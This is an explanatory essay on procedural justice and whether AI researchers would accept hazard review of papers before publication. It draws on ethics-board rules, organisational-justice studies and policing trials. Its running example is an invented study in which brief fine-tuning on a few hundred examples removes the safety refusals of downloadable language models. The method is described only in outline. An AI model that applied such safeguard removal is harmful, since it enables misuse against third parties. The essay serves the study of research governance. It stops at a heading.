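# Procedural justice and whether researchers accept hazard review as legitimate

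## What is hazard review, and what would it mean for researchers to accept it?

Hazard review means checking research before publication for harm that others could cause with its findings, methods, code or models. In artificial intelligence (AI), it covers work such as a technique for removing a chatbot's protections. A conference, a university committee or the researcher's company may carry it out, and some AI companies already review their own researchers' papers. In ordinary peer review, by contrast, other specialists judge whether a paper is correct and worth reading. A correct paper may well be more dangerous than an incorrect one, since a method that doesn't work is of little use to an attacker.

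Reviewers can enforce some decisions. A conference can refuse to publish a paper, and an employer can discipline its staff. But a researcher who has lost patience with the review can post the same material online under another title, or never mention the worrying part. So it matters whether researchers accept the review as well as whether they obey it, and there is reason to think a fair process makes unwelcome decisions easier to accept.

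### An invented paper

Suppose a doctoral student finds a way to weaken the safeguards of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Developers create these safeguards by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help writing malicious software. She briefly trains the model further on a few hundred examples, and it then answers nearly everything. She tries this method on three models that anyone can download. She also gives thirty volunteers a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, half of them with the altered model and half with the original, and records how well they do.

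Someone could misuse this work's method, its code, the altered models, or the finding that the safeguards are so easy to remove. The student, the paper and the panel that reviews it are fictitious.

She submits the paper to a conference that has a hazard panel. A form goes with it, on which she states what a malicious reader could do with the work, how much skill and money he would need, and whether she has warned the developers. The panel writes back with questions. Does the method work on models that people can reach only through a company's website? What does one run cost? Could another scientist check the finding without the exact training examples? She answers, and the panel chooses among five decisions:

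- Publish. The panel concludes that similar methods are already public, or that defenders will gain more from the paper than attackers, and everything appears.
- Change. The paper appears without the training examples and the exact settings, and with a new part on defences.
- Delay. The panel holds the paper for ninety days while developers work on a fix. This helps only if somebody can use the time: a company can repair a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can call back the copies that people have downloaded.
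- Limit access. The paper is public, but the code and the altered models go only to researchers whose identity and purpose someone has checked.
- Withhold. Nothing appears, apart perhaps from a private report to the developers.

Strangers may be harmed if the panel lets too much through. But when it holds too much back, the people who build safeguards don't learn how weak theirs are, and the student may lose a thesis chapter or see a rival publish first, for no benefit to anyone.

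### What the panel cannot see

The student has worked on this for a year, while the panel has a file and perhaps an afternoon to review it. If in the last month she found a cheaper variant of the method that runs in an hour on a home computer, that fact alone could move the decision from "publish" to "limit access", and no member of the panel could guess it from the paper. She decides whether to put it on the form, and she may leave it out without meaning to deceive, because she has tested it only once or is saving it for her next paper.

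Committees that review research on people have the same difficulty. The Institute of Medicine's *Responsible Research* (2003), a report on protecting research participants, noted that a board without its own technical expertise may have nobody to ask except the investigator who submitted the study, who is "obviously not a disinterested party". The committee behind the report wanted experts with no stake in the project to do a separate scientific review first, which would then inform the ethical review.

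The US federal regulations in the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) contain partial remedies. A review board may invite outside specialists, who advise but do not vote, and may send someone to observe the research. It must also have a written procedure for deciding which projects need confirmation from sources other than the investigators that nothing material has changed since the last review.

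A hazard panel could borrow all of this. An outside expert who reran the student's code would learn a good deal about the method she submitted, but probably nothing about the cheap variant, which isn't in that code. Independent checking covers only what the author discloses, so the panel depends largely on her goodwill for the rest.

### Four ways to respond

Suppose the panel decides on "change" and asks her to cut the training examples and the settings.

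She might comply grudgingly, making exactly the cuts the panel asked for because the paper will not appear otherwise, and keeping quiet about the cheap variant because nobody asked. Or she might comply willingly, which means following the rule because she accepts it, even when nobody would notice a breach. In that case she brings up the variant herself, and a year later she still has not posted the settings on her web page.

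If she resists openly, she withdraws the paper, appeals, or argues in public that the panel is wrong. This is uncomfortable for the panel but useful to it, and she may be right. If an earlier paper already contains the same settings, the cuts protect no one. Evasion means appearing to comply while avoiding the review or its effect. She leaves the variant off the form, makes the cuts with a polite note, and later posts the full settings as part of another project.

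The grudging student, the willing one and the evader all return a revised paper without the settings, so the panel can't tell them apart. A 98% compliance rate at a conference would therefore be very weak evidence that researchers accept the review. The conference can clearly see only open resistance, and if it punishes that, it may well get more evasion instead.

In *Over regulating can put subjects at risk* (2006), a trade press article, the research ethicist Patricia Keith-Spiegel feared that an ethics review board's overzealous or uncooperative attitude could drive some research underground. This is one expert's concern and doesn't show how often it happens.

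### Fairness and legitimacy

Social scientists who study fairness distinguish between how an authority makes a decision, what it decides, and how it treats people while deciding.

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of the way a decision is made. If a panel member who is racing the student to publish a similar method votes on her paper, she will think the procedure unfair even if the vote goes her way. Procedural justice includes voice, the chance to put one's case to the decision-maker, whether or not it changes the result. Distributive justice is the perceived fairness of who gains and who loses from the result. The student might object that she loses a chapter of her thesis while the company that released a poorly protected model loses nothing. Interactional justice is the perceived fairness of personal treatment during the decision, including respect and honest explanation. The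 student will find a two-line message citing "safety concerns" much less fair than a call in which the chair goes through the passages that worry the panel and admits where the panel is unsure, even if the decision is the same.

The US regulations give investigators a few procedural protections. According to the eCFR, a board member with a conflicting interest may supply information but not otherwise take part in the review. A board that disapproves a study must give its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond, in person or in writing. A board that only demands modifications must put them in writing, but the same provision does not require it to explain them. A hazard panel that copied this rule word for word would not have to give the student reasons for its cuts.

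Legitimacy concerns the right to decide at all. An authority has perceived legitimacy when the people it governs believe that it is entitled to decide and that they ought to obey it. The panel has perceived legitimacy if the student and her colleagues think it has the right to rule on papers like hers and would feel wrong defying it. An authority has normative legitimacy when it in fact has a good claim to decide, whatever people believe. If every member of the panel works for the company whose model she broke, and she doesn't know it, she may sincerely accept the decision even though the panel has a weak claim to make it. Conversely, researchers may despise a panel that is independent, expert and properly appointed. Surveys and experiments can measure only perceived legitimacy, so evidence that researchers accept a review does not settle whether they ought to.

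### Ethics boards and the people they protect

The closest long-standing parallel to hazard review is the ethics board, a committee whose approval researchers need to study human participants. It is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and often a research ethics committee elsewhere. US regulations require at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, require modifications or disapprove it, and it can suspend one that goes wrong. Scientists have dealt with these boards for decades and have said a lot about them, so the boards are the obvious place to look for evidence on how researchers respond to review.

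The main limit of the comparison is that ethics boards protect participants, while hazard review protects third parties, people outside the research whom it might harm. In the regulations, a human subject is roughly a living person whom an investigator studies through direct contact or through identifiable private information. The student's thirty volunteers fit that description, so a board could ask whether they gave informed consent and whether she keeps their records private. A small-business owner does not fit it if he loses his files to software that a criminal wrote with the altered model. *How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies* makes the same distinction for the partners of patients who interrupt their treatment for a trial. The partners are at risk because of the study, but they are not participants in it.

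The rule doesn't mention such people, and it also excludes some effects on them from review. Section 46.111 of the regulations, which lists the conditions for approval, has boards weigh the risks to subjects against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge. It also states that a board should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

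The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2007), in *Third-Party Risks in Research*, read the criteria as requiring boards to presume that knowledge is good, so that a more important result is automatically a better one. On that reading, the more striking the student's finding is, the more it helps her case before an ethics board, though the same finding might be the entire reason for a hazard panel's concern.

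### Should the boards protect outsiders too?

Bioethicists have debated for twenty years whether review boards should address risks to third parties. David Resnik and Richard Sharp argued in 2006 that the general duty to avoid doing harm obliges boards to do so. Hausman replied that somebody should protect these people, but that boards are the wrong body to do it. He distinguished the risks of conducting research, such as a vaccine trial participant infecting a relative, from the risks of its findings.

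His hardest case for his own view is of the first sort. An ethics board at the University of Wisconsin Medical School had to consider putting a monkey's liver into a dying patient. The patient had little to lose, but the organ might have brought a new infection into the human population. The board confined itself to the patient's interests only after it had assurance that others knew of the wider danger. Hausman conceded the appeal of letting boards handle such cases and gave four reasons against it:

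1. What risks outsiders should bear is a question of public policy, and boards neither make policy nor coordinate their decisions.
2. Research on plants, animals or nanotechnology can hurt outsiders as well, and ethics boards do not review it.
3. A duty to outsiders may compete with the duty to participants.
4. Participants consent to their risks and third parties usually cannot, so third parties presumably need stricter protection of another kind.

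He thought the case was even stronger for the risks posed by research findings. A board attached to one institution, he argued, is too parochial to weigh the benefits and harms of knowledge for everyone, and the people at risk should have some say through representative institutions.

The US government's own advisers partly disagreed. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), SACHRP, the committee that advises the health secretary on research with people, recommended that boards look for risks to outsiders and try to reduce them, provided the risks exceed those of daily life. The committee took seriously the complaint of mission creep, the spread of a review body's demands beyond the harms it was set up to prevent, but did not think it excused ignoring real dangers. It proposed a limit based on what it called causal proximity, or how directly the harm follows from the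 research. If a study examined aggression in the brothers of young offenders, a board should consider whether it might stigmatise their families, but should leave aside as speculative the possibility that it might lead politicians to put such families under surveillance. SACHRP regarded the clause on long-range effects as a "useful boundary" for this purpose.

The question is still disputed. OHRP (2021), the federal office that oversees the boards, had held a workshop on it the year before. In the journal *Bioethics*, *Why IRBs should protect bystanders in human research* (2020) argued that boards are best placed to signal that bystanders deserve protection, sometimes just by certifying that another body, such as a drug regulator, has protected them. *Bystanders and ethical review of research* (2020), in the same issue, opposed widening the boards' remit to cover bystanders. The regulations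 may also change. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, a newsletter post hostile to the plan, reported that the health department had given notice of a revision.

The two camps disagree less about the student's paper than they seem to. For the harm she might enable to occur, a stranger would have to read the paper, decide to misuse it and succeed, and SACHRP calls that sort of chain causally remote. Hausman would also have such harm dealt with elsewhere. Both positions allow that the harm may be important, but neither makes an ethics board responsible for it. A conference's hazard panel would fill that gap, but some of Hausman's objections would still apply, because the panel is also one institution among many and the business owner has no seat on it.

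The difference also affects how well the boards' experience predicts what AI researchers will accept. Either kind of review could draw complaints about slow answers, unexplained demands or reviewers who don't know the field, so the comparison seems fairly safe there. It is weaker on the substance of the decisions. A scientist can usually picture the participant whom an ethics board wants to protect, and she would cause the injury herself. In hazard review, the student can reply in good faith that the criminal is responsible for his own crime and would have found another method anyway. The timing also differs, because research that falls under the US rule may not begin until a board has approved it, whereas hazard review as defined here comes before publication, when the student has already done the work and could lose a year of it.

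## Why would a fair process make people accept decisions they dislike?

A researcher who has to drop a thesis chapter because of a hazard panel's decision would have preferred a different outcome, whatever procedure the panel followed, but she may still think the decision was fair. Colquitt reports in *Organizational Justice* that hundreds of studies have found that people's sense of fairness is distinct from how much they like the result.

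Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 samples of people reacting to decisions about them. The fairness of the procedure affected people's reactions more when the result was bad, and the result affected them more when the procedure was unfair. A student whose paper is approved without cuts or delay will hardly care how the panel reached its decision. So a panel's procedure probably matters most for the papers it cuts, delays or withholds, even if these are a small share.

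### Control over the result, or respect

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker founded this line of research with their book *Procedural Justice* (1975). They compared two kinds of trial in the laboratory. In an adversarial trial, as in American courts, each side chooses its evidence and argues its case. In an inquisitorial trial, an official investigates on the court's behalf. Participants, including those who lost, rated the adversarial trial as fairer.

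Thibaut and Walker explained this by distinguishing decision control, the power to settle the result, from process control, the power to determine what evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears. People who can't settle a dispute themselves will give decision control to a third party, but they want to keep process control because a judge who has heard their best evidence is more likely to give them what they deserve. On this view, the student wants to be heard because she might persuade the panel to leave her settings in.

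The social psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler thought this was only part of the answer. In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), they argued that people care about their standing in the groups they belong to, and judge it by how the group's authorities treat them. A person can conclude that she is a respected member whose opinion counts if an official listens to her carefully, and that she isn't if he cuts her off, whatever he then decides. This relational theory of procedural justice implies that the student would value a hearing from the panel even if she had little hope of changing its mind, particularly if the panel consists of scientists whose respect she wants.

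Cropanzano and colleagues (2001) reviewed why people care about fairness and described a third model, based on moral virtue, alongside the instrumental and relational ones. In this model, people object to unfairness because it is wrong, even if they lose neither advantage nor status. That would explain why a colleague in the next laboratory, who has no paper under review, might also think less of a panel that treated the student badly.

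These theories differ on whether a panel should talk to people after it decides. If people value a hearing only because it may change the result, the panel should listen before it decides, and a conversation afterwards has no value. If they also value the respect a hearing shows them, the later conversation has some value too.

### The voice experiment

Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested exactly this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave 179 undergraduates a task and set each of them a goal for it. The students fell into three groups:

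- Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal.
- Others heard the goal first and gave their opinion afterwards, when it was too late to affect the decision.
- The rest had no chance to give an opinion.

The experimenters also gave some students information relevant to the task, others irrelevant information and others none. They then measured how much control the students felt they had and how fair they thought the procedure was.

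The students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings. Those who spoke afterwards gave lower ratings, but still higher than those of students who had no voice. Relevant information also raised the ratings. The experimenters found that the feeling of control accounted for some of the effect of voice, but not all of it.

The result therefore favours a combination of the two theories. Thibaut and Walker can explain why early voice did better than late voice, since only early voice could have influenced the goal. They have trouble explaining why late voice helped at all, whereas Lind and Tyler would expect it to. A defender of the control theory could reply that some students in the second group still hoped to influence something, and that a few questionnaire items measure such hope only roughly. This might explain some of the benefit of late voice, but it seems unlikely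 to explain all of it.

Later experiments also suggest a mixture of reasons. In the two studies of *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003), participants helped evaluate their own written work and were promised different amounts of influence. Those who valued the chance to express themselves for its own sake gave higher justice ratings. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) reports two laboratory studies in which people's motives for speaking up depended on the authority to whom they brought a grievance.

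The practical lesson for a hazard panel is to hear the author before deciding, or afterwards if there was no time. It is less clear how much weight a researcher would give to each motive. The undergraduates stood to lose almost nothing, while the student could lose a year's work, so she may care more than they did about whether her arguments can still change the decision. If she comes to think the hearing is for show, it may make her angrier than no hearing would have.

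### Leventhal's six rules

Voice is only one part of a fair procedure. In *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (1980), the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules people use to judge whether a procedure is fair. Researchers still use them, and *The Effects of Organizational Justice on Positive Organizational Behavior* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists all six. The rules would apply to a hazard decision roughly as follows.

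1. Consistency: the authority treats similar cases alike. If the panel delayed a company's paper for ninety days, it should not withhold a similar paper by a student. The difficulty is that the hazard itself changes. A method that was harmless when models were weak may be dangerous a year later, and the panel then has to show the second author what has changed.
2. Bias suppression: the decision-makers have no personal stake and have not made up their minds in advance. A panel member with a rival method should stand aside, and so should one who works for a company whose model the student broke. This may leave few people who understand the paper.
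3. Accuracy: the decision rests on good information. Before it cuts the settings, the panel should find out whether an earlier paper already contains them, and perhaps have someone run the code.
4. Correctability: somebody can reverse a mistake. The panel can always release a paper later, but it can't take back one that is already public. This gives it some reason to prefer delay when in doubt, and gives the student good reason to demand an appeal and a date on which the panel will look again.
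5. Representativeness: the procedure takes in the concerns of everyone whom the decision affects. For the student this means voice. But the rule also covers the people who build defences and the small-business owner who might lose his files, and they are unlikely to attend.
6. Ethicality: the procedure itself meets ordinary moral standards. The panel should not search the student's private files, or pass her unpublished method to a competitor while calling him an outside expert.

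Leventhal offered these rules as theory, and the support for them varies. *Formalization and consistency heighten organizational rule following* (Borry and colleagues, 2018) found that people follow rules more when an organisation writes them down and applies them consistently. An appeal may do little good if people are afraid to use it. *Breaking the silence* (Mohiya, 2026), which drew on interviews with 39 employees of a large multinational company in Saudi Arabia and 222 comments from its internal social media, found that fear of reprisal kept people from reporting mistreatment. A doctoral student whose future employers sit on the panel might well have a similar fear.

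The rules can also conflict. Adding outside experts would make the decision more accurate, but more people would then know the dangerous method. A panel that heard everyone with an interest in the paper could easily take six months, and a rival may have published by then.

### From fair treatment to following rules

The voice experiment mainly measured what people thought of a procedure. A hazard panel also needs to know what they do afterwards, particularly when nobody is watching. The best-known evidence on this is Tyler and Blader's *Can Businesses Effectively Regulate Employee Conduct?* (2005), which compared two reasons employees might obey rules at work. One is that they expect managers to notice and punish a breach or reward good conduct. The other is that they regard management as legitimate or share the company's moral values.

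Blader and Tyler described the work in an article for NYU Stern. In the first survey, 540 employees of a multinational bank, most of them with long service and good salaries, rated in confidential questionnaires how often they followed their supervisor's policies, how often they did so even when nobody would know, and how often they neglected the rules. The researchers measured legitimacy by asking whether employees agreed that disobeying a supervisor is seldom justified. They measured sanctions by asking how closely supervisors watched employees and how much it would hurt employees to be caught breaking the rules.

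The second survey covered many companies and industries across the United States. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Rule Adherence*, 4,430 employees took part, and 831 supervisors rated employees' behaviour as a check on what the employees claimed about themselves. The employees' own answers gave this comparison:

| Behaviour | Stronger influence at the bank | Stronger influence in the national survey |
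|---|---|---|
| Following the rules in general | Legitimacy and shared values | Watching and sanctions |
| Following them when nobody would know | Legitimacy and shared values | Legitimacy and shared values |
| Breaking them | Legitimacy and shared values | Legitimacy and shared values |

The exception in the top row matters for hazard review. A conference can probably get the visible cuts by refusing to print the paper without them. But it depends on what Tyler and Blader called deference, the kind of rule-following in the middle row, to hear about the student's cheaper variant. Legitimacy and shared values had more weight in that row in both surveys.

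Tyler (2005), in *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, argued that employees follow rules without supervision when they see the rules as legitimate and the company's values as close to their own, and that fair procedures are the main source of both attitudes. In *Armed and Dangerous*, Tyler, Callahan and Frost extended the argument to police officers and soldiers, and found that legitimacy and moral values also predicted whether they followed rules. Officers and soldiers often work where their superiors can't see them, so in that one respect they resemble researchers more closely than bank clerks do.

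Part of the link that surveys find between legitimacy and obedience may come from asking nearly the same question twice, since someone who believes that disobedience is seldom justified will naturally report that he seldom disobeys. Supervisors' ratings help with this, but supervisors are badly placed to rate what employees do when nobody would know. A survey taken at one time also can't show that fair treatment came before obedience.

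In the national survey, employees who expected to be caught followed the rules more on all three measures, so the results don't show that sanctions are useless. The Institute for Public Relations nevertheless advised managers to reduce or eliminate monitoring, arguing that it undermines people's own motives. That advice goes further than the surveys can support. Tyler (2014), in *Reducing corporate criminality*, was more careful. He noted that legitimacy and sanctions usually coexist, and that sanctions may look weak partly because authorities rarely spend enough on enforcement to make them credible.

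Shared values could be the harder part for hazard review. Tyler pointed out in his 2005 article that it is difficult to make people obey a rule against something they don't think is immoral, such as using copyrighted software illegally. Many AI researchers regard publishing their code as good scientific practice because others can then check it. A researcher who believes this may find the panel polite, competent and impartial, and still think it is asking her to do something slightly wrong. A fair hearing may bring her closer to the panel's view, but the panel would probably also need to convince her that this particular code could hurt someone.

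### What a correlation of −0.2 means

Other researchers have directly measured how strongly a sense of unfairness correlates with misconduct at work, such as theft, sabotage or deliberately ignoring instructions. A correlation is a number from −1 to +1. Zero means no straight-line relationship, and a negative number means that people who score higher on one measure tend to score lower on the other.

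*Dark Tetrad and workplace deviance* (Fernández-del-Río, Castro and Ramos-Villagrasa, 2022) summarises two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. Cohen-Charash and Spector (2001) found that misconduct had an average correlation of −0.22 with procedural justice and −0.28 with distributive justice. Berry, Ones and Sackett (2007) found correlations between −0.20 and −0.25 for procedural and interactional justice, but only −0.07 to −0.17 for distributive justice. The 2022 paper's own survey of 613 Spanish employees found somewhat weaker correlations, from −0.12 to −0.19.

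A correlation of about −0.2 is small. Its square is 0.04, so perceived fairness is associated with about 4% of the variation in misconduct. The rest reflects other factors, such as personality, opportunity, money troubles and errors in the questionnaire. Knowing that a researcher feels unfairly treated would therefore barely help a panel predict whether she will evade it.

The link is more useful in a large group. Suppose, for simplicity, that fairness ratings and rule-breaking both follow a bell curve among 2,000 authors, with a correlation of −0.2. About 564 of the 1,000 who feel less fairly treated would then be in the worse half for rule-breaking, compared with about 436 of the other 1,000. The gap is wider among the 100 authors who break the rules most, about 66 of whom would come from the group that feels less fairly treated. A hazard panel should care especially about these authors,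 because one who posts a working attack can undo the restraint of hundreds.

These figures show a correlation, so a panel that improved its procedures could not count on moving people from one group to the other. People who break rules may call them unfair afterwards, and some people may be inclined both to break rules and to call them unfair.

Tyler described sanctions as having a limited effect because workplace incentives explained only around 10% of the variation in employees' behaviour, and the risk of punishment only about 5% of the variation in drug use. A correlation of −0.2 between fairness and misconduct is also small by this standard, since it explains about 4% of the variation. These figures come from different studies with different measures, so they can't show whether fairness or sanctions work better, but they don't support the idea that a panel could rely on fairness alone.

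The two meta-analyses disagree about distributive justice, the fairness of the result, so they don't settle whether the procedure or the result matters more either. Pan and colleagues surveyed 2,566 employees of Chinese manufacturers, then had 747 employees read invented workplace stories and imagine how they or the character would react. In this second study, procedural justice explained more of employees' helpful behaviour than distributive justice did. But Pan and colleagues also cited earlier work by McFarlin and Sweeney, who found that distributive justice better predicted satisfaction with personal results such as pay. This division seems sensible, since a fair process might keep the student willing to deal with the panel again even though she could still resent losing the chapter. The panel should probably also reduce the loss if it can, for instance by certifying the finished work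 for her thesis committee.

*Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001) pooled 183 studies and found that the kinds of justice overlap a good deal, but each contributes separately to people's overall sense of fairness. Someone who thinks a procedure is unfair will often think the result and the treatment are unfair too, so it is hard to tell from a survey which of them she is reacting to.

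### Explanations

Explanation is probably the easiest part of fair treatment to improve, and there is fairly good evidence that it helps. Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To justify or excuse?*, pooled 54 independent samples and found that explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and how they responded to it, including whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew.

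In a field experiment, Greenberg (1990) measured employee theft at manufacturing plants during a temporary 15% pay cut. Theft rose among the employees whose pay fell, but it rose less where managers explained the cut thoroughly and with sympathy than where they explained it briefly, even though both groups lost the same share of their pay. The study covered so few plants that differences between the workforces could account for some of the result. But because people hide theft, the study is better evidence about evasion than a questionnaire on attitudes would be.

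The type of explanation matters too. Decision-makers can offer an excuse, denying full responsibility because, for example, the law left no choice, or a justification, accepting responsibility and arguing that the decision was right. Excuses generally worked better, provided people believed them, according to PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication that reported on the meta-analysis by Shaw and colleagues.

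A hazard panel can honestly offer an excuse when a developer has asked for ninety days to repair a fault, or when a law forbids publication. Usually, though, the panel itself has judged the paper too dangerous in its present form, so only a justification would be honest. If it blames "policy" for a decision it was free to make differently, a student author may accept this until she meets another author for whom the panel made an exception.

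A panel can usually discuss its reasons freely with the author, even when it may have to keep them from the public. A detailed account of why a method is dangerous could help someone use it, but the author invented the method. Explaining the decision is harder when the panel knows of another group's unpublished work that makes hers more dangerous. The panel can then tell her that part of the reason is confidential, and perhaps let an outsider she trusts look at the evidence.

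## When does a fair process fail to win acceptance?

A hazard panel that hears authors and explains its decisions assumes that fair treatment causes acceptance. Most of the evidence for this comes from surveys, and the strongest disagreement about what such surveys can prove is among policing researchers. Nagin and Telep (2020) argued in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* that no one had yet shown that fair treatment by the police makes people more law-abiding.

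### What surveys can't settle

In Tyler's theory, fair treatment by officers leads people to regard the police as legitimate, which in turn leads them to obey the law. These three things tend to go together in surveys, but the causation may run in the opposite direction. Trinkner (2019) notes in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory* that people who already regard the police as legitimate may see the same officer as fairer than others do, and that people's own obedience may affect how fair and legitimate they think he is.

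Nagin and Telep said their argument went beyond a call for a randomised experiment. They argued that people form their opinions of the police over a lifetime, from history, culture, neighbours and family, so a few polite encounters are unlikely to change them much. They also doubted that politeness would reduce violence or theft, because the laws against these have a legitimacy that doesn't depend on the police.

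Both arguments are weaker for hazard review. A conference panel is new, so the student who broke the safeguards has no lifelong opinion of it. No rule about publishing attack code has the standing of the law against theft. But the student may well already have a settled opinion of AI companies, or of the senior colleagues on the panel.

Defenders of the theory have better evidence than one-off surveys. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of the field, describes how Tyler questioned the same Chicago residents twice. Their initial opinions of the police and courts predicted their later obedience better than their initial obedience predicted their later opinions. This makes it less likely that obedience simply shaped opinions, though an upbringing that produced both respect and obedience could still explain some of the result. MacCoun judged that fairness and legitimacy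 almost surely influence each other.

In a national survey, Gibson found that perceived fairness correlated with legitimacy at 0.42, and legitimacy with acceptance of decisions at 0.15. Fairness and acceptance correlated at only 0.05, which could have been chance, and Gibson took this as evidence against Tyler's theory. Tyler and a colleague replied that if fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy, the expected correlation is the product of the other two (0.42 × 0.15), or about 0.06, which is close to what Gibson found. The arithmetic is right, but a correlation of 0.06 accounts for only about 0.4% of the variation in acceptance, so even if the theory is correct, fairness had very little effect on acceptance in this survey.

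Fair treatment can also be more closely linked to acceptance than to compliance. Tyler and Huo asked Californians about their encounters with legal authorities. In their statistical model, as MacCoun reported it, trust in the official had a weight of 0.46 in predicting whether people accepted the decision, and fair treatment had a weight of 0.32. In predicting whether people complied, the weights were 0.12 and 0.06. Tyler and Huo explained that fear can make people comply with decisions they don't accept. If so, trust and fair treatment may predict compliance better when a panel can't enforce it, such as when it relies on the student to mention her cheaper variant, but their survey didn't test that.

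The most encouraging field result in MacCoun's review comes from civil lawsuits in which the parties could refuse an arbitrator's award and go to trial. In predicting whether they accepted the award, their view of the procedure had a weight of 0.47 and the size of the award had a weight of 0.20. The litigants were making a real choice about their own money, but those inclined to settle may also have been inclined to call the hearing fair.

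### A trial on 120 streets

*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial, which this dispute had lacked. Telep was one of the two critics. The researchers matched 28 patrol officers in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, in pairs. They randomly chose one from each pair for a 40-hour course on giving people a voice, staying neutral, and showing respect and trustworthy motives. The other officers had half a day of training on hot-spot tactics. The researchers also randomly assigned half of 120 crime hot spots, each a stretch of residential street between two intersections, to each group of officers, who patrolled them for nine months.

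Observers who didn't know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts, and interviewers surveyed residents before and after. The table gives most differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

| Measure | Trained officers or their streets, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Fair conduct in observed encounters | 0.39 higher |
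| Disrespect in observed encounters | 0.51 lower |
| Arrests by the officers | More than 60% fewer |
| Residents' belief that police harass people on their street | 0.47 lower |
| Residents' belief that police use too much force | 0.34 lower |
| Residents' rating of police fairness | 0.10 higher, within chance |
| Legitimacy of police on the street | 0.11 lower, within chance |
| Legitimacy of police in the city | 0.11 higher, within chance |
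| Recorded crime during the trial | 14% lower |
| Residents' calls to report crime | 9% fewer, within chance |

The course changed how officers behaved, and residents had fewer complaints about harassment and force. But residents did not come to see the police as fairer or more legitimate. Recorded crime fell relative to the other streets, but legitimacy can hardly explain the fall if it did not change. Weisburd and colleagues stated that their findings do not support the full theory that fair treatment increases legitimacy, which in turn increases obedience.

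The crime result is uncertain. In the six months after the trial, the gap narrowed to 10%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Fewer arrests might also have led to fewer crime reports, although the drop in crime was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers in both groups made few arrests.

The result on legitimacy also has limits. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.2 or more, so they could have missed a smaller one. Other officers did roughly half the policing on the trained officers' streets. The interviewers questioned the first eligible adult they reached in a household, who may never have met a trained officer. This last point matters for hazard review because authors deal with the panel directly. A conference that trained its reviewers in the same way might well satisfy those authors without changing how the rest of the field saw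 the panel.

Other experiments have been more favourable to the theory. In a thesis that used a randomised Scottish trial and several experiments with online participants in the United States and Britain, Posch concluded that the causal evidence supports a central role for procedural justice. Researchers increasingly test the theory with vignettes, short invented encounters with the police, though *Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice theory in the Netherlands* (2026) warned of limitations in this work. Vignettes can show that fair treatment changes what people think of an officer, but participants who say they would obey haven't had to give anything up. *The limits of procedural justice* found little evidence in three decades of research that deliberate efforts to make policing fairer would substantially improve public cooperation.

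### Unwelcome decisions and wrong ones

Brockner and Wiesenfeld found that procedure matters most when results are bad. Part of their evidence comes from a study of 106 researchers who had submitted articles to the *Journal of Applied Psychology* and been either rejected or invited to revise. The quality of the explanation was more closely tied to how fair the result seemed among rejected researchers than among those invited to revise. In another study, of 732 office workers facing a smoking ban, careful explanation and considerate treatment mattered most to the heaviest smokers.

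The pattern is probably less regular than these cases suggest. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's main table includes only studies that found this kind of interaction between procedure and result, and a footnote cites several that found none or the reverse.

One proposed explanation is that people accept a bad result out of self-interest, because a fair procedure promises better results later. This would apply well to an author who expects to submit ten more papers, but a student about to leave research has much less reason to care how the panel would treat her next time.

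A fair procedure can also make a bad result hurt more. According to *High procedural fairness* (2002), fairness weakens the effect of the result on what employees think of the organisation but strengthens its effect on what they think of themselves, because they can no longer blame the process. A hazard panel can partly protect authors from this when it withholds a paper because the method works so well, by telling them that this is the reason.

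All of this concerns results that are bad for the person who receives them. The psychologist Linda Skitka studied results that people believe are morally wrong. She used the term "moral mandate" for a strong attitude rooted in moral conviction. Mullen and Nadler explained in *Moral spillovers* that a person's attitude to abortion is a mandate if it is extreme, important and certain, and if she also ties it to her core moral values. Skitka and Houston (2001) argued that people value the self-respect that comes from living up to their moral standards, and will sometimes make extreme sacrifices to defend those standards.

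In work summarised by MacCoun, people judged the verdict in a criminal case. When the defendant's guilt was unclear, a proper procedure affected how they rated the verdict. When they had independent evidence that he was innocent, they thought a conviction was unfair no matter how properly the court had behaved. *Do the Means Always Justify the Ends* (Skitka, 2002) also reported that moral conviction predicted acceptance of court and legislative decisions better than procedural fairness did.

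Napier and Tyler (2008), in *Does Moral Conviction Really Override Concerns About Procedural Justice?*, reanalysed the 2002 data and a second study, about Elián González, a Cuban boy whom US agents seized in a raid during a dispute over his return to Cuba. In the González study, about 17% of participants had a moral mandate that he should stay in the United States, and 37.5% that he should go back. People's earlier view of the procedure affected all their later judgements, whether or not they had a mandate. In the 2002 data, it affected how fair they later thought the procedure was, but not how fair they thought the result was. Napier and Tyler suspected a fault in the questionnaire. Convictions about abortion and immigration accounted for 30% of the variation in how fair people rated a decision on gay rights, so the fairness question may have been measuring moral conviction again.

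Skitka and Mullen (2008), in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns*, defended their analysis but conceded that people's earlier view of a procedure sometimes predicts their later view of it, even when they have moral convictions about the result. An author could still agree that a hazard review panel had heard her fairly and refuse to accept its decision.

### Two kinds of conviction among AI researchers

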